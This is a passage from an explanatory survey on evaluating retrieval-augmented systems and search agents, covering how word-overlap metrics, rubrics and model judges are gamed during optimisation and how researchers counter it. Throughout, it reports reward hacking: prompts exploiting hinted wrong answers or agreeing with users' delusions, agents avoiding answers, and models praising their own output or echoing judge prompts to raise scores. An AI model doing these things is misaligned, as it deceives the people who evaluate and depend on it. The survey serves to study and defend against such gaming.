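The study also doesn't show that the judge's choice was better, because no one ranked the configurations by human judgement. Ragas can penalise a true and useful detail because the reference leaves it out, so its score may favour answers that are too brief. In the headphones case, a reply that also explained how to pack them for posting would lose points if the reference didn't mention packing. Token recall could be the better guide for users who want everything relevant, and the judge could be better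 for users who want a short answer.

The improvements carried over to separate test questions, but the team scored those with the same metric, so someone would still have to read the answers to check whether they had improved. IBM has released the outputs of every configuration. The product-documentation dataset has only 30 test questions, so comparing the best Llama configuration with the best Granite one would mean reading 60 answers.

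The metric can also affect a search very early. Trying about ten configurations matched the result of testing all 162. Because the generator mattered more than any other setting, one of the most efficient methods chose it first. On the Wikipedia dataset with short answers, this method could find a top configuration in three trials. A team using it with token recall as its metric might reject Llama almost immediately and spend the remaining trials adjusting the retriever for another model.

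### Summarisers and prompts under stronger pressure

Reinforcement learning optimises a metric harder than choosing from 162 configurations does. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward. The version trained only on this reward had the highest ROUGE-L score, but readers found its summaries the least readable. Combining the reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries gave a lower ROUGE-L score and more readable text.

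In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had a model write many summaries of each text and kept the one that scored highest, either on ROUGE or on a model trained on people's preferences. As the number of candidates grew, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, with ROUGE than with the preference model. ROUGE matched people's preferences slightly more often than chance on summaries from the weaker models, but only about as often as chance on those from the best model.

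Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran the prompt optimiser GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. None of the rewards was a keyword check, but one resembled a faulty answer key. In that task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward only by giving the hinted answer. Another reward encouraged the model to agree with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

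GEPA tries a prompt on a small batch of tasks and shows the replies and their rewards to a second model, which proposes a new prompt. If the average reward rises, GEPA tests the new prompt on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. Validation used the same faulty reward, so it could not expose the problem. Across the three tasks, optimisation generally raised the measured reward and lowered the true one. In these runs, however, Biddulph and Carroll had told the second model to look for loopholes, so the results don't show how often an ordinary run would find them.

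The loophole in a keyword check would be easy to find, because every high-scoring reply contains the same few words. GEPA can also take written feedback on each reply, so if the shop's check returned "missing: warranty", the optimiser would not have to infer the rule from the scores.

The shop would at least have a chance of noticing the exploit by reading the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts which often caused the model to exploit the reward usually described how to do it in plain language. When another model was told which exploit to remove, it deleted those instructions, and the measured reward fell while the true reward rose. In the shop's prompt, it would delete the instruction to put all four keywords in every reply.

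## Search agents trained on word-overlap rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so there is no bad instruction for a developer to delete. Developers who train agents to search for answers have often used word matching as the reward, but they disagree about which kind. Token F1 gives partial credit, which may help an agent learn from near misses that exact match scores as 0, or may just teach it to collect matching words.

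### Search-R1 and its exact-match reward

Many of these developers build on Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in 2025. The agent writes out its reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the passages it returns and repeats this until it writes an answer. A program then scores the whole attempt based only on the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if that answer exactly matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't.

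A reward teaches an agent only if it differs between attempts. In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts each question several times, and the program compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

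One example question in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asks who defined management by the acronym POSDCORB. The reference answer is "Luther Gulick". Suppose an agent makes five attempts:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Advantage under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Luther Halsey Gulick" | 0 | 0.8 | +1.75 |
| "Martin Luther King" | 0 | 0.4 | +0.50 |
| Three answers with no shared words | 0 | 0 | −0.75 each |

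With exact match, the agent learns nothing, even though one of its answers is correct. With F1, it learns to prefer the correct answer, but it also becomes more likely to answer "Martin Luther King".

F1 can reward hedging too. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to Paris and London as the answer. Naming one city gives an expected score of 0.5 under both exact match and F1. Answering "Paris, London" scores 0 on exact match but 0.67 on F1, whichever city is correct.

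### An agent that stopped answering

Xu and colleagues trained agents of two sizes, based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They kept the prompt, questions and training algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The scores below are averages over seven sets of test questions:

| Training reward | 7B: exact match | 7B: F1 | 3B: exact match | 3B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
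| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with two penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The agents trained on plain F1 did worse than those trained on exact match, even when tested on F1. The difference was clear for the larger model and slight for the smaller one.

Early in training, the larger F1 agent's answers were about 18% longer on average, which would fit some hedging, though Xu and colleagues don't report looking for it. They found a bigger problem later in training. The training score sometimes fell sharply, along with the share of questions the agent answered, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this *answer avoidance*, and explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both score 0, so the agent loses nothing by not answering when it would have been wrong.

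That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives 0 to both a missing answer and a wrong one. If anything, partial credit should make answering more attractive. Training on exact match also broke down when Xu and colleagues used a prompt that required explicit reasoning after each new piece of information, and the agent began to refuse questions. Scoring missing and wrong answers equally allows the agent to avoid answering, but something else, perhaps instability in the training itself, seems to trigger the avoidance.

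The repair was to subtract a little for skipping either step:

Reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

A completely wrong answer after a search still scores 0, but giving no answer after a search now scores −0.1. With these penalties, F1 training overtook exact-match training at both model sizes. The 7B model's lead was only 0.7 points, based on one reported result per reward, and the exact-match agent was still ahead on two of the seven test sets. Xu and colleagues also don't report exact match with the same penalties, so some of the gain may come from the penalties rather than partial credit.

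Every question in these tests has an answer, so declining to answer is never correct. But the online shop's customers will sometimes ask things that its help pages don't cover. Under the repaired reward, an assistant that admits it can't find the answer could score lower than one that makes something up, depending on whether the program counts the admission as an answer. The shop would want the admission to score higher, for example by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an honest "I don't know" and −0.5 for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise the assistant's expected score only if its chance of being right was above one in three.

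### A smaller model with the opposite result

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found that exact match was a worse reward than F1. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on questions that require linking two to four facts. They compared exact match, plain F1, and F1 with a *format floor*, which gives 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. They ran the training three times for each reward, with different random seeds.

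The best checkpoints from the first 180 training steps had an average exact-match score on the test questions of 0.271 under the exact-match reward, 0.305 under plain F1 and 0.307 under F1 with the floor. The untrained model scored 0.092. The exact-match reward came last for all three seeds. If the three rewards were equally good, a reward chosen in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last all three times.

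The likely reason is a lack of signal. At the first checkpoint, only about 4.5% of the agent's answers were exact matches. If every question were equally hard, 79% of groups of five attempts would contain no exact match (0.955⁵) and so teach the agent nothing. Groups of 16 would reduce this to 48%, and Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that using larger groups might work as well as changing the reward. They didn't record how often all the rewards in a group were the same, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

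Training with exact match may also just be slower. In the longest set of runs, the exact-match agent's best score rose from 0.249 by step 180 to 0.318 by about step 310. That put it slightly ahead of the agent with the format floor (0.309) but behind the plain F1 agent (0.352).

On questions that needed several facts, the exact-match agent failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. All three agents did best when they finished after two searches. In those attempts, the exact-match agent was narrowly the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison is rough because the attempts an agent finishes may be on easier questions.

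The two studies favour different rewards, but in both, the lower-scoring agent often failed because it gave no answer. A developer comparing rewards should record the share of questions answered separately from the accuracy of those answers. Otherwise, an agent that often fails to finish can appear to lack knowledge.

It isn't clear why plain F1 led the agent to stop answering in one study but not in the other. Model size doesn't seem to explain it, since Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which F1 beat exact match on a 7B model. The format floor doesn't seem to explain it either, because their plain F1 agent had no floor and kept answering. The studies also used different training algorithms, model generations and training questions.

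The small-agent study also shows why developers shouldn't compare training scores across rewards. In one set of runs, the agent with the format floor reached the highest training reward (0.358) but had the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%). The exact-match agent's reward peaked at 0.216, with a match rate of 21.6%. The floor had raised the score by giving credit for wrong answers in the right format. The match rates were almost equal, and the floor agent did better on the test questions on average, so these results don't mean that the floor made the agent worse.

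### Five rewards added together

A developer who wants an agent to search well, as well as answer correctly, can add rewards for its behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes doing this with a 4-billion-parameter agent. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- F1 between the answer and the reference
- a bonus for *grounding*, which compared the answer's words with the retrieved passages
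- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar queries
- a penalty for badly formed tool calls

At step 500, the agent averaged 26.8% exact match on held-out questions. By step 1,000, that had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score stayed at about 0.50. Training broke down at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the agent was running out of room for its answers and doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

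Verma's explanation is that the agent could earn points for good behaviour without answering correctly. The grounding bonus was a word-overlap check, so a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage could earn it. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the accompanying figures show about one query per question at step 1,000. Since every extra search carries a penalty, searching once and copying a phrase would be an easy way to score well.

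Verma's solution was a *correctness gate*, which multiplies the behaviour terms by a number that depends on F1:

Reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (grounding bonus − penalties)

The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so most of the gating comes from multiplying by F1 itself. Suppose the behaviour terms add up to +0.3 for a tidy attempt and −0.3 for a wasteful one:

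| Attempt | F1 | Behaviour terms | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and tidy | 1 | +0.3 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and tidy | 0 | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong and wasteful | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong but similar wording, tidy | 0.75 | +0.3 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

For the right answer, the gate is 1 × 0.731, so the reward is 1 + 0.731 × 0.3, or about 1.22. For a wrong answer with no shared words, the gate is 0, so tidy behaviour adds nothing to the reward.

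The gate also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that is going to fail can repeat the same query ten times without losing any reward. A developer could leave the penalties outside the gate, but then the agent would lose the least reward on a hard question by giving up without searching, and the reward would need something like Xu and colleagues' penalties for skipping a step.

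The last row of the table shows another weakness, which is that the gate measures word overlap and not correctness. The shop's wrong reply, "60 days from delivery", has an F1 of 0.75, which would open the gate more than halfway and earn a reward of 0.90.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent's reward from rising as its performance fell. The gated agent averaged 28.2% on six sets of test questions, while a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent trained on exact match had a published average of 33.9%. Search-R1 used about eight times as much data in each training step, so this isn't a fair test of the two rewards, but it gives no evidence that the more elaborate reward produces a better agent.

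Verma's account is also inconsistent. Chapter 31 attributes the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% to the five-part sum, while chapter 13 attributes it to an F1 reward. The five-part explanation is probably right, since chapter 31 gives the most detail and a later chapter refers back to it. Chapter 31 also describes the ungated sum as collapsing, but chapter 33 lists it as surviving with worse results. F1 alone did no better in Verma's tests. The agent trained on it made more and more pointless searches until training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

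These results come from one author's runs, and the measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't explained that 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall attributed to the reward. The example is more useful for showing how a summed reward can go wrong than for estimating how much damage it does.

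### Points for format

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare added and gated rewards more clearly in *QuarkMedSearch*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese by searching the web. When they added points for correct formatting to the points for a correct answer, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room, because even a wrong answer earned some points if it was in the right format.

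Lin and colleagues then paid for format only when the answer was right:

- 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format
- 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format
- 0 for anything else

With this reward, correctness and format improved together. Lin and colleagues evaluated with a model judge, so word matching doesn't seem to have caused the original problem. Verma's gate follows the same principle, but here a wrong answer that partly matches doesn't open the gate.

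This result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' repair, which subtracts 0.1 when there is no answer. That is equivalent to adding 0.1 when there is an answer and then subtracting 0.1 from every attempt. The constant makes no difference in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway. Xu and colleagues used PPO, which also measures rewards against an expected level, so their penalty works much like the bonus for answering that seems to have misled the medical agent.

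The questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' 7B exact-match agent made about two searches per question, so an agent like it gives up little by answering promptly. Another agent needed an average of 27 tool calls per question on a sample of the medical training questions. An agent that answers such a question early for a bonus may abandon a search that would have succeeded. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that developers should be most careful about rewarding finished answers when tasks are long.

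### Query rewriters that copied the query

An agent can settle on an easy habit even when its reward doesn't involve answers. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. The reward was NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier training methods, they found that models tended to copy the original query.

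At the start of training, copying the original query was the better strategy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, the original queries scored 0.663 and the untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. A model that rewrote queries would usually lose points before training improved its rewrites.

Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged rewriting, and then added a small penalty for returning the query unchanged:

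| Training set-up | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt said to keep the query if no rewrite was better | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt encouraged rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Same prompt, with a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new prompt eliminated most of the copied queries. The penalty removed nearly all the rest, but the score fell slightly, perhaps because some of the original queries were already the best available. Changing one word is also enough to avoid a penalty for exact copies.

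Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking. The problem was that the model stopped looking for better queries. The score itself was accurate, since the copied queries did retrieve useful documents. A developer can spot this by scoring the unchanged query as a baseline. If the trained rewriter scores almost the same, it may not be doing anything.

### What exact match cannot see

Exact match is harder to exploit than F1, because hedging and borrowed words get no reward. That makes it a reasonable choice if the untrained agent already gets some questions right, so that its groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. But it doesn't show whether the agent found the answer or guessed it.

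In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared Search-R1 with a version with an added format reward. They used a model to check whether the agent's written reasoning after each search used the passages it had just retrieved. They also checked whether the final answer appeared in the reasoning immediately before it.

| | Search-R1 | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.431 | 0.436 |
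| Reasoning used the retrieved passages | 0.608 | 0.363 |
| Answer appeared in the final reasoning | 0.808 | 0.150 |

A developer watching only exact match would have seen a tiny improvement. When Zhou and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the agent with the format reward often searched again without discussing the results. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

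These figures don't prove that the agent was guessing, since a model can use a passage without writing about it. But the transcripts had become much less useful for tracing where an answer came from.

Many shops accept returns for 30 days, so an agent could answer "30 days" from its training data without reading the shop's policy, and exact match would give it full marks. The shop can test for this by changing the policy to 37 days in a copy of its help pages and updating the reference answer to match. An agent that relies on memory will probably still answer "30 days" and fail.

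## Whether model judges hold up when systems are optimised against them

Exact match and token F1 fail mainly because they compare words. A model judge that compares meaning should reject "60 days from delivery" and give no credit to a reply that only lists keywords. But a judge also makes mistakes, and an optimiser may be able to find them.

### A report writer with inside knowledge

Dietz and colleagues built a RAG system called Crucible to see how far inside knowledge of an evaluation could raise a system's score. They ran it on the 19 TREC report requests whose nuggets the assessors had written without a language model. A program called AutoArgue judged the reports using the same model as Crucible, Llama 3.3 70B.

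Crucible works like a nugget evaluation in reverse. It reads the retrieved documents and writes its own list of questions that a good report should answer. It then extracts sentences that answer them and assembles the best ones into a report, citing the source of each. Dietz and colleagues tested what different kinds of inside knowledge were worth:

| What the developers knew | How they used it | Relative change in the judge's scores |
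|---|---|---|
| The evaluation rewards nuggets and supported citations | Designed Crucible around both | 16% to 100% above GINGER, a similar system built for another evaluation |
| The judge's prompts | Ran each candidate sentence through them and dropped those that failed | Citation support up 18% to 33%, depending on the filter |
| The assessors' nuggets | Gave them to Crucible in place of its own list | Nugget recall up 44% to 59% |

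With both the prompts and the nuggets, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, nugget density, relevant sentences and citation support.

The comparison with GINGER is the weakest evidence, since the two systems differ in more than their developers' knowledge of the test. The nugget result is an extreme case, because real developers would have to guess the list of nuggets. Crucible generated at least one item without being shown the list, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be easier when a model has drafted the official nuggets, as in AutoNuggetizer, because a similar model inside the RAG system may draft the same ones.

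The reports behind the 0.99 score may still be excellent if they cover everything the assessors wanted and have sound citations. But the score no longer measures whether Crucible can work out what matters in a request, which it would have to do for a new request without the list.

No outside assessor graded these reports. Dietz and colleagues compared two of them, one from the basic system and one from the version that knew the prompts and nuggets, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. The basic system's report had more figures on court cases and settlements, while the other report named the parties more clearly. One team member also found its citations more faithful, and the team recommends that future systems adopt the citation filter. This is only one pair of reports, but it suggests that some of what the judge rewarded was a real improvement.

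In TREC 2025, automatic judging barely separated the filtered versions of Crucible, while human annotators in another track could still distinguish between the team's methods. In the automatically judged track, the citation filter raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the track where people marked the citations, the precision of the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks and answers, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 does not measure the judge's error.

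### When every system contains the judge

The same thing can happen to a whole ranking of systems. UMBRELA is a model judge that grades how relevant a retrieved passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared UMBRELA with human assessors at TREC's 2024 RAG track and concluded that it could replace them for comparing runs, although the human assessors applied stricter standards. Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* by asking what would happen if every system used UMBRELA as its final reranker.

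They took the track's submitted runs, re-sorted each one's passages by UMBRELA's grades, and ranked the runs again by UMBRELA's labels and by the human ones. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, fell:

| Runs compared | Original runs | After re-sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
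| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The fair comparison is among the top 60 runs, where agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The often-quoted 0.89 includes 15 weak runs that any grader could place at the bottom. Agreement among the best runs was already poor before re-sorting, so circular use explains only part of the 0.38. People had also judged just 27 queries, so chance could have a large effect on how runs of similar quality were ranked.

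The inflated scores are harder to dismiss. Twelve re-sorted runs scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels, close to a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human labels.

Yet re-sorting also consistently improved the runs by human judgement. Clarke's team had also entered two real runs that used model judgements in this way. One re-sorted the track's baseline run and moved it from ninth to fourth in the human ranking. The team designed the other to exploit the automatic evaluation, and it came fifth by UMBRELA but 28th by the human assessors. A judge can therefore be a useful component, as long as you evaluate the finished system with a different measurement. If the shop uses a judge to filter out unsupported replies, its replies may well improve, but the same judge will overstate the improvement.

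### Gains from training on rubrics

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a judge, and here too the early results were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies against it. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, than a model trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. A similar comparison in science showed a 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

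GPT-4o mini also judged the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% gain may come from response patterns that only this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because each question has a fixed answer. In a further experiment, plain ratings led to a HealthBench score of 23.9%, ratings with a reference answer to 31.7%, and rubrics to 35.9%. Most of the improvement over plain ratings therefore came with the reference answer.

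The best favourable case for agents is *DR Tulu*, in which Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search the web and write long reports with citations. The agent first imitated transcripts from GPT-5, which brought its average score on four benchmarks to 53.9. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards then raised the average to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's research agent.

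At each training step, a model compared the agent's latest attempts and wrote new rubric criteria. Some rewarded useful discoveries, and others penalised tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The program then kept the criteria whose scores varied most between attempts. Without the new criteria, the average was at most two points lower, so the initial rubrics, which a model wrote after a web search, probably produced most of the gain.

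All four benchmarks score reports against rubrics, which could favour an agent trained on rubrics. But the agent also improved from 58.0 to 61.3 on short factual questions, although its reinforcement learning had used only long-form prompts. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not always lead to better benchmark results. *Dr.Credit* (2026) used rubrics to credit individual tool calls as well as the final report, and its 8-billion-parameter agent beat the open research agents in its comparison.

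### The judge's score rises and quality falls

Later experiments kept a second judge out of training to see whether such gains were real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies took no part in the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the stronger one on 92%.

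Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end | Stronger judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

About two-thirds of what the weak judge newly rewarded late in the medical run was wrong in the panel's view. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge for both training and testing, which is another reason to treat their HealthBench figure with caution.

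The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Using the shop's rubric as an example, a judge might:

- pass "states that the window has closed and gives the 30-day limit" when the reply does only one of these
- infer that the window has closed from a reply that never says so
- accept a general remark about refunds in place of the specific fact

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the share of mistakes in each group was almost the same. Splitting compound criteria into narrow questions should help with the first group.

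In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the decline more closely. They again used GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same replies to separate test questions. On the medical test, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The score Claude gave peaked there at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On the science test, the score Claude gave dropped more than 21 points from its peak.

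Strictness alone would lower a judge's scores throughout, but it wouldn't make them start falling while the other judge's kept rising. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also arise if Claude made more mistakes as the replies changed, but they consider this less likely, partly because the replies became repetitive and formulaic late in training.

Their remedy is to hide a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion always counts towards the score. All attempts at a question are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. On the science test, this left the final score at about 53% instead of 46%, but still more than 16 points below its peak. Hiding criteria barely changed the peak, so a developer with a second judge could do about as well without it by keeping the model from the best checkpoint.

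### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare replies from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. During training, replies became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

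No person settled the disagreement between the two sets of verdicts, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether heavier penalties would have prevented the decline. But like token recall, a list of things to mention rewards longer replies, even when the judge grades by meaning.

Rubrics written by models can be wrong as well as incomplete, especially when the documents contain no answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 such tasks. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

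Across 150 of the tasks, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases under rubrics from eleven models. The attacker could read the rubric and was trying to exploit it, so ordinary training might expose fewer of these flaws, or expose them more slowly. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the attacker never succeeded in exploiting rubrics based on a checked statement of what the evidence allowed.

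### Replies that praise themselves

Some exploits are unrelated to the grading criteria. For example, a model may learn to praise its own replies because the judge gives such replies higher marks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding a known bias to a judge. Their training reward was the ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if the reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when a model began to exploit the bonus.

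It did so in six of eight runs. Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit favoured words at about step 116 but didn't begin to exploit self-praise until about step 478. It exploited features sooner if they already tended to appear in good replies. A short trial run could therefore miss exploitation that would appear later.

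The bonus was artificial, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a real model during training. The model simulates environments for agents, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Its scores went up without the simulation becoming more accurate.

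The Qwen team made three changes:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and returns a plain pass or fail. The team combined the judge's scores and these checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's prompt identifies content that has only one correct form, and the judge marks it by exact match.
- A program extracts the prediction before judging, so that the judge never sees the model's reasoning or any praise in it.

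The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable but does not report how much each change contributed. The first change works because no wording can influence the program's result, as with a database check on a refund. But the check makes up so small a share of the reward that it can only limit the damage.

### Graders learned from labels

AutoMetrics, a method from Ryan and colleagues, is the strongest sign that a judge can safely guide prompt optimisation. It starts from fewer than 100 labelled outputs. A model proposes criteria and rubrics, judges score the outputs on each, and a regression finds the weighted combination that best predicts the labels. AutoMetrics discards generated graders that receive negative weights.

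The test used 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, 25 for building the graders and optimising the agent and 25 for the final test. The optimiser GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt using either the learned graders or the benchmark's true reward. On the test tasks, the unoptimised agent succeeded in 60% of trials. Optimising on the learned graders raised this to 72% (± 6 points), and optimising on the true reward raised it to 68% (± 11 points). The 4-point difference equals one task out of 25 and is well within the noise, so the result shows only that the learned graders were about as useful as the true reward.

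The final score came from the true reward, so the agent really had improved. Many judge experiments lack this check. But Ryan and colleagues also took the labels from the true reward instead of from people, whose opinions would be less consistent and might miss failures in the database. They found that graders built with one model worked less well when another model ran them. GEPA stopped after about 2,000 trials, so the experiment is weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs, where the worst declines appeared.

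### Keeping part of the test out of reach

Inside knowledge of the nuggets did the most damage in the Crucible study, so one defence is to keep them secret. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system to a platform without seeing the nuggets or the judge's prompts. In a small company, one person could keep the final test questions and nuggets private while others write the assistant's prompts.

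Secrecy offers limited protection because developers can guess some nuggets and learn from the scores without seeing the questions. Choosing between configurations by their hidden-test scores is also optimisation, so the shop should use the hidden questions rarely and replace them once they have influenced a decision.

Another defence is to use a different judge for the final test, which cost often makes necessary anyway. Yang and colleagues could afford Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for occasional checks, because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini in their experiment. The second judge should sometimes work without the rubric, because two judges with the same rubric will both miss whatever it omits.

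A different judge can still share the first one's weaknesses. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, a model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test after self-praise training and 33.3 after clean training. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher than the clean one, at 10.5 against 8.5. The choice of judge also affects how much gaming a developer finds. Qin and colleagues tested the same 45 rubrics and answers, changing only the final verifier's configuration, and measured exploitation rates from 33% to 76%.

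Using several judges helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of bad replies, and a reply must pass all three. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of bad replies get through. If they all make the same mistakes, 10% still do, and an optimiser will move towards replies that fool all three. Requiring all three to pass a reply also rejects more good ones. If each judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies and their errors are independent, together they will fail about 14%.

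Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't detect criteria the rubric lacks.

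Rubrics can also change along with the system, as they did for DR Tulu. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that this approach responds only to tricks the model has already tried. Before training begins, it instead simulates attacks on a rubric and repairs the weaknesses they expose.

Human review is the hardest check to optimise against by accident, because the optimiser never receives the reviewers' marks. But it is slow, and a small random sample can miss rare exploits. Reviewers would find exploits faster by reading the replies whose scores rose most after a change. They should also see replies from before and after the change without knowing which is which, since someone who has just seen the score rise may expect the new replies to be better.

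## Whether to grade an agent's result, its steps or its account of them

An agent's run leaves more to grade than a RAG system's answer does. Suppose the customer whose parcel arrived five weeks ago asks the shop's agent for a refund. The agent looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, reads the returns policy and explains that the 30-day window has closed. The shop could grade three things:

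- The result: a program queries the database and confirms that it contains no refund for this order.
- The steps: a program searches the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, read the policy and never called the refund tool.
- The account: a model judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent handled the request properly.

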